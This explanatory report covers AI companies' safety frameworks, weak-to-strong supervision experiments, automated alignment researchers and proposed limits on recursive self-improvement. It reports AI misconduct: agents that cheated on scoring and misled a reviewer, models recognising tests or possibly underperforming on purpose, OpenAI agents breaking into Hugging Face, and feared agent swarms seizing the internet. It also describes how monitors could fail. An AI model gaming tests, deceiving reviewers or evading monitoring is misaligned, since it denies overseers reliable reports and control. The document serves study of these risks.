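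Researchers have direct evidence that models recognise tests. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that signs of this rose from 2% to 20.6% of cases during one OpenAI training run. Recognition makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret, though it isn't deception, and a model may behave just as well when it believes a situation is real.

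Suppose Larkfield gives a model 100 opportunities to sabotage code, and the model takes none of them. If it recognised 20 as tests, the other 80 are useful evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. A much more capable model might recognise 99, which would leave Larkfield with only one useful result. Larkfield might not know this, because it can count only the cases in which the model shows some sign of recognition.

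A model that recognizes a test is less of a problem when the test measures ability, because the model will still show what it can do unless it deliberately underperforms. OpenAI may respond to deliberate underperformance by assuming a cautious upper bound on the model's ability. For a model suspected of hiding superhuman research skill, a truly cautious bound would be above the Critical threshold. The rule is sound, but it would then require OpenAI to stop work on its most valuable model because of an ability its tests had failed to find.

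There is less evidence on monitoring. OpenAI has stated that monitorability fell in Astra, but one decline doesn't prove that every more capable model will be harder to monitor. OpenAI also tests models before internal deployment, which gives it a chance to hold back any that are harder to monitor. Still, its highest tier for loss of control describes a model that monitors can no longer reliably catch. OpenAI evidently considers such a model possible, and monitoring could not be the main safeguard against it.

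Anthropic raised a related worry about its own organisation in the filing that Zinner quotes. As Claude does more of the research, the company "may lose visibility across certain processes", and people may find it hard to understand or control what is happening. Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" system that would record critical development work and use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. Because only AI could read that much material, Anthropic would depend on its monitoring models to be honest and competent. Even complete records would be of limited use if nobody could follow the research in them.

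### Internal use and late warnings

Companies use their best models before the public can. The Indian Express reports that the models behind Anthropic's acceleration included three it had not released, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. These internal models made it hard to believe that Anthropic's rate of progress had not changed. Thezvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that it had not, apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos.

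This matters more for automated research than for weapons, because a model generally has to reach outsiders before it can help them build a weapon, but it can speed up AI research without leaving the company. Google's deployment measures for misuse apply only to outside releases. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to close the gap. OpenAI reviews models before deploying them internally, and Anthropic must report on much riskier internal models within 30 days, which is a long time given that such a model could already be helping to train its successor.

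Companies can also learn too late that they have crossed a threshold. In its original stock-market filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that such a delay had already occurred. The main reason for these delays is that a new model's benchmark scores reflect research that people and AI systems did months earlier.

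Anthropic's and OpenAI's timetables make the problem worse. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If progress doubled in speed, a year's worth at the old pace could occur between reports. One measure for OpenAI's Critical level requires progress to be five times as fast for several months. With a generational improvement every four weeks, about three would occur in three months, before OpenAI could confirm that the measure had been met. The other sign of the Critical level, a superhuman research agent, could be confirmed sooner if OpenAI had a convincing test for one.

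Such tests are becoming less useful. Benzinga (2026) reported that in August Anthropic became less confident that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured improvements. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure in public models. Companies can miss simpler problems too. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier that helps protect against chemical and biological weapons.

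### Safeguards that nobody has specified

The missing safeguards are the easiest part of the argument to establish. In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI sets no standard for a model that can fully automate AI research. Anthropic once promised to define each safety level before reaching the one below it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had activated ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4 in the detail it had promised. Anthropic called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to its October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels worked. It later added that its policy at the time did include capability thresholds for ASL-4. That policy still lacked the detailed warning tests Anthropic had originally promised.

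But a framework can also work by stopping a company from building a superintelligence, even if it can't make one safe. OpenAI's rule does this on paper, because the lack of a Critical standard triggers a halt. Critics who fault OpenAI for having no such standard are therefore partly objecting to a rule that requires the company to stop.

The rule is weaker in practice because OpenAI also decides when it has specified enough, as it did with Astra. That may have been reasonable for a model that hacks well, since people know a lot about defending computers and can test the defences. For a system that could outthink its overseers, OpenAI could write a standard just as quickly but have no reliable way to tell whether it worked.

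### Whether there would be time to correct mistakes

The companies have learned mostly from their failures. OpenAI extended its monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic rewrote an ambiguous clause after critics accused the company of breaching it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied the dangers of superintelligence since the early 2000s, thinks this way of learning will not work for much longer. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Engineers normally make a technology safe by studying its failures, they say, but nobody would survive a superintelligence's first serious failure to study it. They want governments to stop anyone from building one.

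MIRI's conclusion is much stronger than its five premises support. The premises imply that a company might fail to notice or contain a dangerous system, but the conclusion also requires that the system would almost certainly want things incompatible with human survival. Yet even someone who puts the probability of that at 10% would have reason to reject a safety procedure that works only if people survive its mistakes.

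In the essay that thezvi quotes, Amodei replies that the dangers depend on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". He wants to slow progress enough for safety work to keep up. According to Freedom Bunker, he also calls full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", and believes that current AI can't do it but may be able to soon. OpenAI took a similar view in 2025, when it described AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe.

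Some evidence supports this gradual picture. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. People still direct the research, and AI speeds them up. Published estimates of the acceleration also rose over several weeks, where outsiders could see them, and Anthropic declared its threshold met while Mythos 5.2 still seemed to it far from replacing its researchers. If progress continues in steps of this size, the last safe model will be similar to the first dangerous one, and much of what developers learn from the safe model should apply to the dangerous one.

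Thezvi accepts that for today's systems, safeguards solve most of the problems in practice. But he objects that Amodei asserts, without explaining why, that good management and moderate caution will also be enough for far more capable systems. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but thezvi sees no explanation of how Amodei would find that out. This criticism is fair, because the evidence would have to come from the same tests and monitors that the argument above gives reason to doubt.

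Amodei, too, writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", and he wants Congress to require a waiting period before new models help to build their successors. He and his critics agree more than they appear to about whether voluntary frameworks could handle superintelligence by themselves. They disagree about whether a company can build it safely under better rules.

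Much therefore depends on how quickly AI improves. Thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also cites Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and found near-full automation of its research plausible by the end of 2027. Such projections assume that no obstacle slows progress. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months, but its understanding changed several times during the assessment. Forecasters have recently underestimated the pace of progress. By thezvi's account, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

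Gradual progress can still be too fast for these frameworks. Confirmation that Astra had Critical cyber ability came only 25 days after OpenAI first warned that it might. At double the original pace, which is roughly what METR thinks Anthropic has reached, Larkfield's safety margin would last less than four months. If the pace doubled again, Larkfield would have less than two months to build its safeguards, and would be judging them with tests the model might recognise.

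## What research have companies and independent groups done on superintelligence?

Researchers have no superintelligence to test, so they mostly experiment with weaker systems. In some experiments, a small model supervises a larger one. In others, AI agents repair faults that people can already measure. Some of the results are good, but none shows that people could supervise a system far more capable than themselves. OpenAI ran the most ambitious company programme but ended it after ten months, amid complaints that it lacked computing power. Companies increasingly hope that AI will do this research.

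### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning a superintelligence. A solution would have to convince other experts in machine learning and safety.

OpenAI conceded that existing methods would not be enough to align superintelligence. Companies shape a chatbot's behaviour largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more common. This stops working once people can't tell good answers from bad ones. The team therefore planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast computing power to run it and align more capable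 systems step by step. The team also planned to train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to check that its methods caught them.

OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for this work. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, reports that nobody told the team whether this meant 20% in each year, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The pledge covered only compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so it would shrink as a share of the total as the company bought more. OpenAI also pledged the compute to the problem, not to the team alone, so it could have counted other teams' work toward the pledge.

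Even so, the team seems to have received far less compute than OpenAI had pledged, on any natural reading of the pledge. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The sources were anonymous, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Most of the sources thought the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. One thought it had existed from the start. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

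Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, into its wider research arm. One argument for this arrangement is that safety researchers who work beside the people training a model can influence it earlier. But Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, accepted that critics had good reason to doubt whether safety would get enough priority. The change also made it harder to hold OpenAI to its pledge, because no single team could now compare its budget with the promised 20%.

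### Can a weak model supervise a strong one?

The team's main experiment outlived it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a weak model in place of human supervisors and a strong model in place of a superintelligence. The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
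2. Train a large model on those labels, and measure how well it does on questions with known answers.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the best it could have done.

The result is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (strong model's score with weak labels − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's score with correct labels − weak model's score)

Suppose the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model would score 90% if it learned from correct answers. If the strong model scores 75% after learning from the weak model, it has closed 15 points of the 30-point gap, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than the weak model, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct answers.

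Burns and colleagues suggest that the student, a large model, can outperform its only teacher because it has already learned much of what it needs from its earlier training on text. The weak labels mainly show it which task to do. For example, a model that can write complicated code can probably also tell, to some extent, whether the code does what the user asked.

The strong models nearly always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts.

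| Task | PGR with simple training | PGR with the best improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | About 25% with the weakest teacher and strongest student; often above 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% for that same weakest-strongest pair |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest teachers; sometimes above 40% when the models were close in ability | Higher, especially for large students, when intermediate models passed the labels up in smaller steps |
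| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | About 30% to 40%, partly by using correct answers to decide when to stop training |

The large gain on the language benchmarks came from rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher. Without this reward, students copied some of their teachers' mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, a student often improved at first and then got worse, because it was also learning the teacher's errors.

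The weakest results were in predicting which answers people prefer. They matter most for safety because this prediction is a central step in RLHF, and so was the task closest to how companies align chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

They also gave two reasons why even the good results may be too optimistic. A superintelligence trained on human writing would be very good at predicting what people think, so it might copy human errors more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's errors. And GPT-4's training text probably included tasks like the benchmarks, written by people who could do them, but no such text exists for abilities that no person has. Calculating the PGR also requires correct answers, which nobody will have for tasks that only a superintelligence can do.

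### What later experiments found

Research since then has improved the methods without removing the basic limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical bounds on the strong model's errors and traces the main limits to the training goal and the teacher's quality. It advises against training for too long. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) similarly finds that the strong model's performance drifts towards the teacher's unless something constrains the training.

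The size of the gap between teacher and student also matters. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) improved much more with a teacher of its own size than with one of 1.5 billion. This is discouraging if the teacher is a person and the student is a superintelligence, but it gives some support to the idea of aligning each model with help from a slightly weaker one.

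Other researchers have tried to help students learn more from weak teachers. The method in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) skips labels that are likely to do harm, and it outperformed methods that use every label. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that teachers become less consistent when new examples differ from those they learned on. Its remedy is to use several teachers and let the student learn how much weight to give each. The student usually gave the most weight to the best teacher without being told which one it was. But *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) found a substantial gap between what current techniques achieve and what should be possible.

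In April 2026, Anthropic reported in *Automated Alignment Researchers* that AI agents had found a much larger improvement. Two human researchers first spent seven days on the problem with a pair of small open models and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000.

The best method also did well on mathematics (0.94) and less well on code (0.47). The second-best method made results on code worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training system, there was no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one idea this way, with a simple scoring method, so the result isn't strong evidence that such methods never transfer. But the agents had plainly found something that suited two particular small models, and the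 score of 0.97 doesn't mean they had nearly solved weak-to-strong supervision.

The agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge and read off the result. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

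Anthropic published a larger study in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested whether agents could repair ten known faults in other models. (Kirchner had been one of the researchers behind the 2023 experiment. He and Burns had left OpenAI by August 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported.) The faults were:

- telling users what they want to hear (sycophancy);
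- obeying harmful requests in disguise (jailbreaks);
- following instructions hidden in a document or tool output (prompt injection);
- seeking power;
- deception;
- making claims that a source does not support (hallucination);
- social bias;
- violating privacy;
- exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants (reward hacking);
- concealing uncertainty.

For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up, and tried it on a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. The agents could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model or train on the tests. A separate monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, checked the code before each attempt.

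Each method's score combined three to five public tests, and a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero. The researchers also kept one test hidden from the agents and used Petri, a tool that generates new situations to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

The agents made progress on all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the distance to a perfect score, depending on the fault. The best methods also beat the untrained model on every hidden test and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

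Anthropic says that the agents did this without degrading the models' other abilities, but in the full study the models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods still passed the check because it had too few questions to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check could rule out a collapse in abilities but could not show that they were unchanged.

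### The comparison with human researchers

The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten faults. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to devise a method. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

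Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the human researchers could not test an idea and improve it. The agents could try about 150 methods per fault and keep the best. Test scores contain some luck, so the highest of 150 tends to overstate how well its method works. The scoring rule also disadvantaged anyone with a single attempt. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would score zero, and a researcher who saw that result would fix the failure on the third test. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on other abilities.

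For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 85% is the average of the best results from several runs, while the 20% is the average of all six human proposals. Anthropic says Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

The study does show that agents can search cheaply through many plausible methods. They cost about $4 an hour to run, while Anthropic paid the researchers $150 an hour. The agents also seemed to need little direction. Thirty further runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own. But most of the agents' ideas were not very original. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used versions of one published technique.

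### Using a weaker Claude to align a stronger one

In a last experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of its normal alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on Petri, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, reached 72%.

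This is the closest anyone has come to testing OpenAI's 2023 plan on a commercial model, and the result is encouraging. But the two models were very close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Sonnet 5 was also working to improve its score on Petri, the same tool that produced the final figure, so some of the gain may not carry over to real use. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvements would survive the long further training on other tasks that companies normally give their models.

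### Who checks the automated researcher?

People want AI's help to align a superintelligence because they can't judge its behaviour themselves, but they then have to trust the AI that helps them. If that AI is misaligned, it could recommend a training method that looks good in every test but leaves its successor with the same hidden aims. An honest but mistaken AI could do similar damage.

In 2023, OpenAI planned to make the first helper only about as capable as a person, so that people could still check its work. That may be enough where checking is easy. In the August study, a separate program ran the tests, so nobody had to trust an agent's opinion of its own method. Chen and colleagues chose the ten faults partly for this reason. They cite Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automated researchers are more dangerous on problems where people must judge the answer and may judge it wrongly.

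Many of the central questions about superintelligence are of that kind. For example, no public benchmark tests whether a system much more capable than its testers will stay honest when it no longer needs their approval. In its April report, Anthropic warns that AI could eventually produce an "alien science" that people cannot verify.

The agents' cheating gives some idea of how this could go wrong. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents only reran the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods that the study reports as its best came from these attempts. The monitors caught much of the cheating because the agents wrote down what they were doing, and Anthropic warns that future models may not. Using the same model for the agents and their monitor is another weakness,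 because the monitor may share the agents' blind spots or aims.

OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months after the Superalignment team's deadline for solving alignment. The new target covers AI research in general, so such a system could speed up work on capabilities as well as safety. Capabilities work may benefit more because its results are easier to measure. Chen and colleagues share this worry. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test, but some faults may appear only after a model has worked for days, which would make each attempt slow.

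### Google DeepMind's approach

Google DeepMind is more cautious about relying on automated researchers. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues see them as a way to speed up alignment research, not as its main goal. The paper describes how the company intends to prevent severe harm from AGI, and they call it a research agenda with many unsolved problems. It focuses on misuse and misalignment, and leaves out both accidents and the harms that arise when many people and AI systems interact.

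The approach rests on several assumptions about how AI will develop.

| Assumption | What follows for Google's approach |
|---|---|
| Nothing fundamental stops AI at the human level | People will need AI to help them supervise AI |
| Powerful AI by 2030 is plausible | Safeguards should fit current training methods and be quick to apply |
| AI that automates research could set off accelerating progress | AI may have to do more of the safety work |
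| Abilities will not jump suddenly when computing power and research effort grow gradually | Google can test its methods as models improve, and leave much more capable systems until later |

The approach depends most on the last assumption, which rules out a single step from today's chatbots to a system that could replace all human workers. Shah and colleagues accept that their approach would very probably miss some major problem if such a jump happened. The assumption still allows fast progress. It holds even if computing power doubles every month, as long as each doubling brings only a modest improvement.

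Google plans two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, which requires people to judge work they may not fully understand. One proposal is debate, in which two copies of a model look for flaws in each other's answers and explain them to a human judge. A person might never notice a subtle error in a long proof but could probably follow the other copy's explanation of it. Debate works only if flaws are easier to expose than to hide.

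The second line of defence assumes the training has failed. Google would treat the model like an employee who might be a spy, limiting its access and monitoring its actions. A monitor that uses little compute would check everything and pass suspicious cases to a better one. The paper warns against training the model on what the monitors find, because the model might learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of giving it up.

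Shah and colleagues also describe four kinds of safety case. A developer could argue that a model is unable to cause severe harm, that supervisors would stop it, that its training gave it the right aims, or that researchers understand its inner workings well enough to certify it. Shah and colleagues expected the first argument to stop applying soon and thought the last was still far off, so developers would have to depend largely on supervision and training.

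The paper does not claim to have a plan for superintelligence. It covers AI that performs at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It leaves to future work the new risks of superintelligence and the possibility that a system's goals drift over time. Some of its methods are meant for models more capable than their supervisors, but the paper does not say how large that gap can be before the methods stop working. Limiting the research this way is sensible, provided someone does the remaining work before it is needed.

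### Companies and teams named for superintelligence

Several organisations have put superintelligence in their names, but the name is a poor guide to how much safety research they publish. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. Its one stated goal and product is a safe superintelligence, and it plans to improve its AI's abilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Its founders argued that having no other products would protect the work from commercial pressure. But SSI has published very little about its methods, and it was not among the twelve developers whose safety frameworks METR compared in December 2025. Outsiders therefore have almost no way to tell whether its safety work is ahead of its AI's abilities.

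Microsoft announced a superintelligence team in November 2025 under Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its consumer AI business. Suleyman wants a "humanist" superintelligence that serves people and stays under their control, and named medicine as an early use. This aim is narrower than SSI's and probably safer, if Microsoft keeps to it. But Suleyman said much more about the kind of system Microsoft wants than about how to make sure it gets one.

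Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs in mid-2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has promised a "personal superintelligence" that helps each user pursue their own goals. Meta's safety framework contains the most detailed rules published by any of the three organisations, but they don't cover how to supervise a system that people can no longer evaluate. None of the three appears to have published a research plan on that question as detailed as Google DeepMind's.

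### Independent research

MIRI worked on the mathematical theory of aligned AI for most of its history. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication first, because it thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time. Other researchers who looked at the same problems were less pessimistic. MIRI still does some technical work, much of it on how governments could restrict AI development and verify that others were doing the same.

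The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit from which METR later separated, has continued to work on theory. Its best-known problem is Eliciting Latent Knowledge. Suppose an AI guards a diamond, and a thief tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. The AI may have enough information to work out that the diamond is gone. But if people trained it by rewarding answers that looked right to them, it might have learned to report whatever a person watching the camera would believe. In most of its training, those answers would have been the same as honest ones.

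Burns and colleagues worried about the same failure in their experiments. But they measured how often a model was right on average, while the theorists want a method that works even in the worst case. A method with a PGR of 0.97 could still fail in the few situations where deceiving people would benefit a model most. However, the experiments have produced usable methods, and nobody has yet solved the worst-case problem.

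In 2025, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, sketched a safety case for using an AI agent to do research inside an AI company. The case relies on training the agent through debate. The developer would have to show that the agent had become good at debating, that this made it mostly honest, that it would stay honest in use, and that its job could tolerate occasional mistakes. The sketch is useful because researchers can test these claims separately, although nobody can yet establish all four.

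### How much staff and compute goes to this work?

None of the leading companies appears to publish regular figures for the share of staff or computing power it devotes to superintelligence safety. The reported 1% to 2% for Superalignment is a rare estimate, and it is more than two years old. Newer figures cover other things, such as how much computing power OpenAI's monitoring uses, but that monitoring protects current models and is not research on controlling much more capable ones.

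A company could also reach almost any figure by choosing what to count. Work that makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably is alignment research in one sense, but it also improves the product. Outsiders would need to know which projects each company counted before comparing their shares.

Funding for independent research is small by the industry's standards. OpenAI has given $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the AI Security Institute, and says the grant helps make the fund one of the largest of its kind. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid its human researchers, the grant would pay for about 50,000 hours of work if none of the money went to computing power. That is roughly 25 people working for a year, or about the size of the Superalignment team when OpenAI closed it.

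## What limits on superintelligence have the companies proposed?

Anthropic has proposed limiting how soon a new model may help build its successors, and OpenAI has proposed limiting how far AI may exceed people. Both companies set out their plans in November 2026 and want them to apply to every leading developer. So far the only limit in force is a 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment. OpenAI has suggested a way to measure its limit but hasn't said what the limit should be.

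### From single dangers to overall pace

The early safety frameworks dealt with each danger separately. This approach works poorly for superintelligence, which could be dangerous in ways that nobody had listed. A limit on overall capability, or on the pace of progress, doesn't require anyone to identify each danger in advance.

The strictest demand came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Its Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. No company has accepted the condition of public support, although OpenAI now says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed people.

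Anthropic floated a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause AI development in June 2026, according to Scientific American. It was loosely modeled on the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. All the leading labs would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed down. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who called this "cost-free" rhetoric about an option the company did not plan to take. He had a point, since Anthropic would not have to do anything until every rival joined.

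In July, AI company employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

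Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Current models give researchers a great deal of evidence about what goes wrong. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support,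 presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reports that the September essay already mentioned a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement as a subject for global talks. By 30 November, Amodei wanted the United States to write one into law.

### Five principles for a law

Amodei called his second essay an early outline of possible legislation. The details below come from InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

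1. Companies assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as the risks of releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test the most advanced models, with authority to block unsafe ones.
3. Companies give embedded evaluators access close to an employee's.
4. Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
5. If a model's capabilities pass certain limits and its safeguards have not improved to match, the law can block its training or use.

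The fifth principle could have the most effect because it would turn the if-then promise in the early frameworks into a legal duty, which a company could not escape by rewriting its own policy. It is also the vaguest, because Amodei has not specified the limits. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Anthropic prefers to base limits on tests of what models can do but has not named a concrete measure.

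thezvi supports the first two principles but doubts that they would have any teeth. He can't see how to specify a risk report that Meta or xAI would find hard to game if they wanted to. Anthropic could do the same, he adds, having already written one framework for California's law and another that it treats as the real one. Much would depend on whether the testers could block a model because the evidence for its safety was weak, or would have to prove that it was dangerous.

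### How the waiting period would work

In Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction. The delay would give people time to test a new model more thoroughly and improve its security before it influences the next one. Regulators could extend the delay, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026).

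Even if building a model took no time, a 14-day wait before each model could help build the next would allow only about 26 generations a year. A 60-day wait would allow about six, and a 90-day wait about four. The third column of the table adds four weeks of work for each generation, the pace that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses to illustrate its Critical level for self-improvement.

| Wait | Most generations in a year | With four weeks of work on each | Total waiting over six generations |
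|---|---|---|---|
| None | No ceiling | 13 | None |
| 14 days | 26 | 9 | 12 weeks |
| 60 days | 6 | 4 | About 12 months |
| 90 days | 4 | 3 | About 18 months |

At that pace, Anthropic's 14-day wait would reduce the number of generations by about a third, and a 60-day wait would reduce it by about two-thirds. If each generation took six months, the 14-day wait would matter less because it would add only 8% to that time.

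The last column uses an assumption from *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, supposes that once recursive self-improvement takes off, the level of capability he fears is six generations of Claude away, and he thinks even this is optimistic. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he should stop.

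The wait Amodei wants Congress to require would add 12 to 18 months over six model generations, which roughly meets his own standard of an extra year or two. Anthropic's 14-day experiment would add less than three months over the same six generations. Amodei presents the 14 days as a small first step, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). According to The Straits Times, he also argues that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor at once, and says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

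The real delay would be shorter than the table suggests, because while a new model waits, the company's staff can keep working on its successor with help from older models. The rule slows the loop in which each model improves the next, but it does not limit how much better each generation may be. A company could respond by building fewer models, each a larger improvement on the last.

### What counts as a new model, and as safety work?

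Anthropic's rule applies to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", which could mean a model that beats any company's best model or one that beats only the developer's own best model. Under the first reading, a developer in second place would never have to wait, while under the second, every developer would, including those far behind.

Small improvements are harder to deal with. Suppose Larkfield finishes a model in March and improves it a little every week with further training. If each weekly version counts as new, the 14-day wait restarts every week and Larkfield can never use its latest version for research. If none counts, Larkfield could have a far better model by June that has never been subject to the wait. A workable law would probably need to measure total improvement since the last model that was subject to the wait, and require a new wait once that total passed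 a fixed amount.

The 14 days also begin only after training ends. Developers now train a model in several phases, and it isn't always obvious when the last one is over. An unfinished version might already be good enough to help with research.

Alignment, security and other safety work are exempt from the wait. This makes sense because the wait exists to let safety catch up, and denying safety researchers the best research assistant would slow them down. But much research advances both safety and capabilities. If Larkfield's new model finds out why training runs keep failing, the next model may be both more predictable and more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety. Anthropic could partly answer this objection by logging every use of a model during its wait and letting the embedded evaluators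 read the log.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

On 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI proposed two principles for standards that all developers would share. The first is to set "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is to require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

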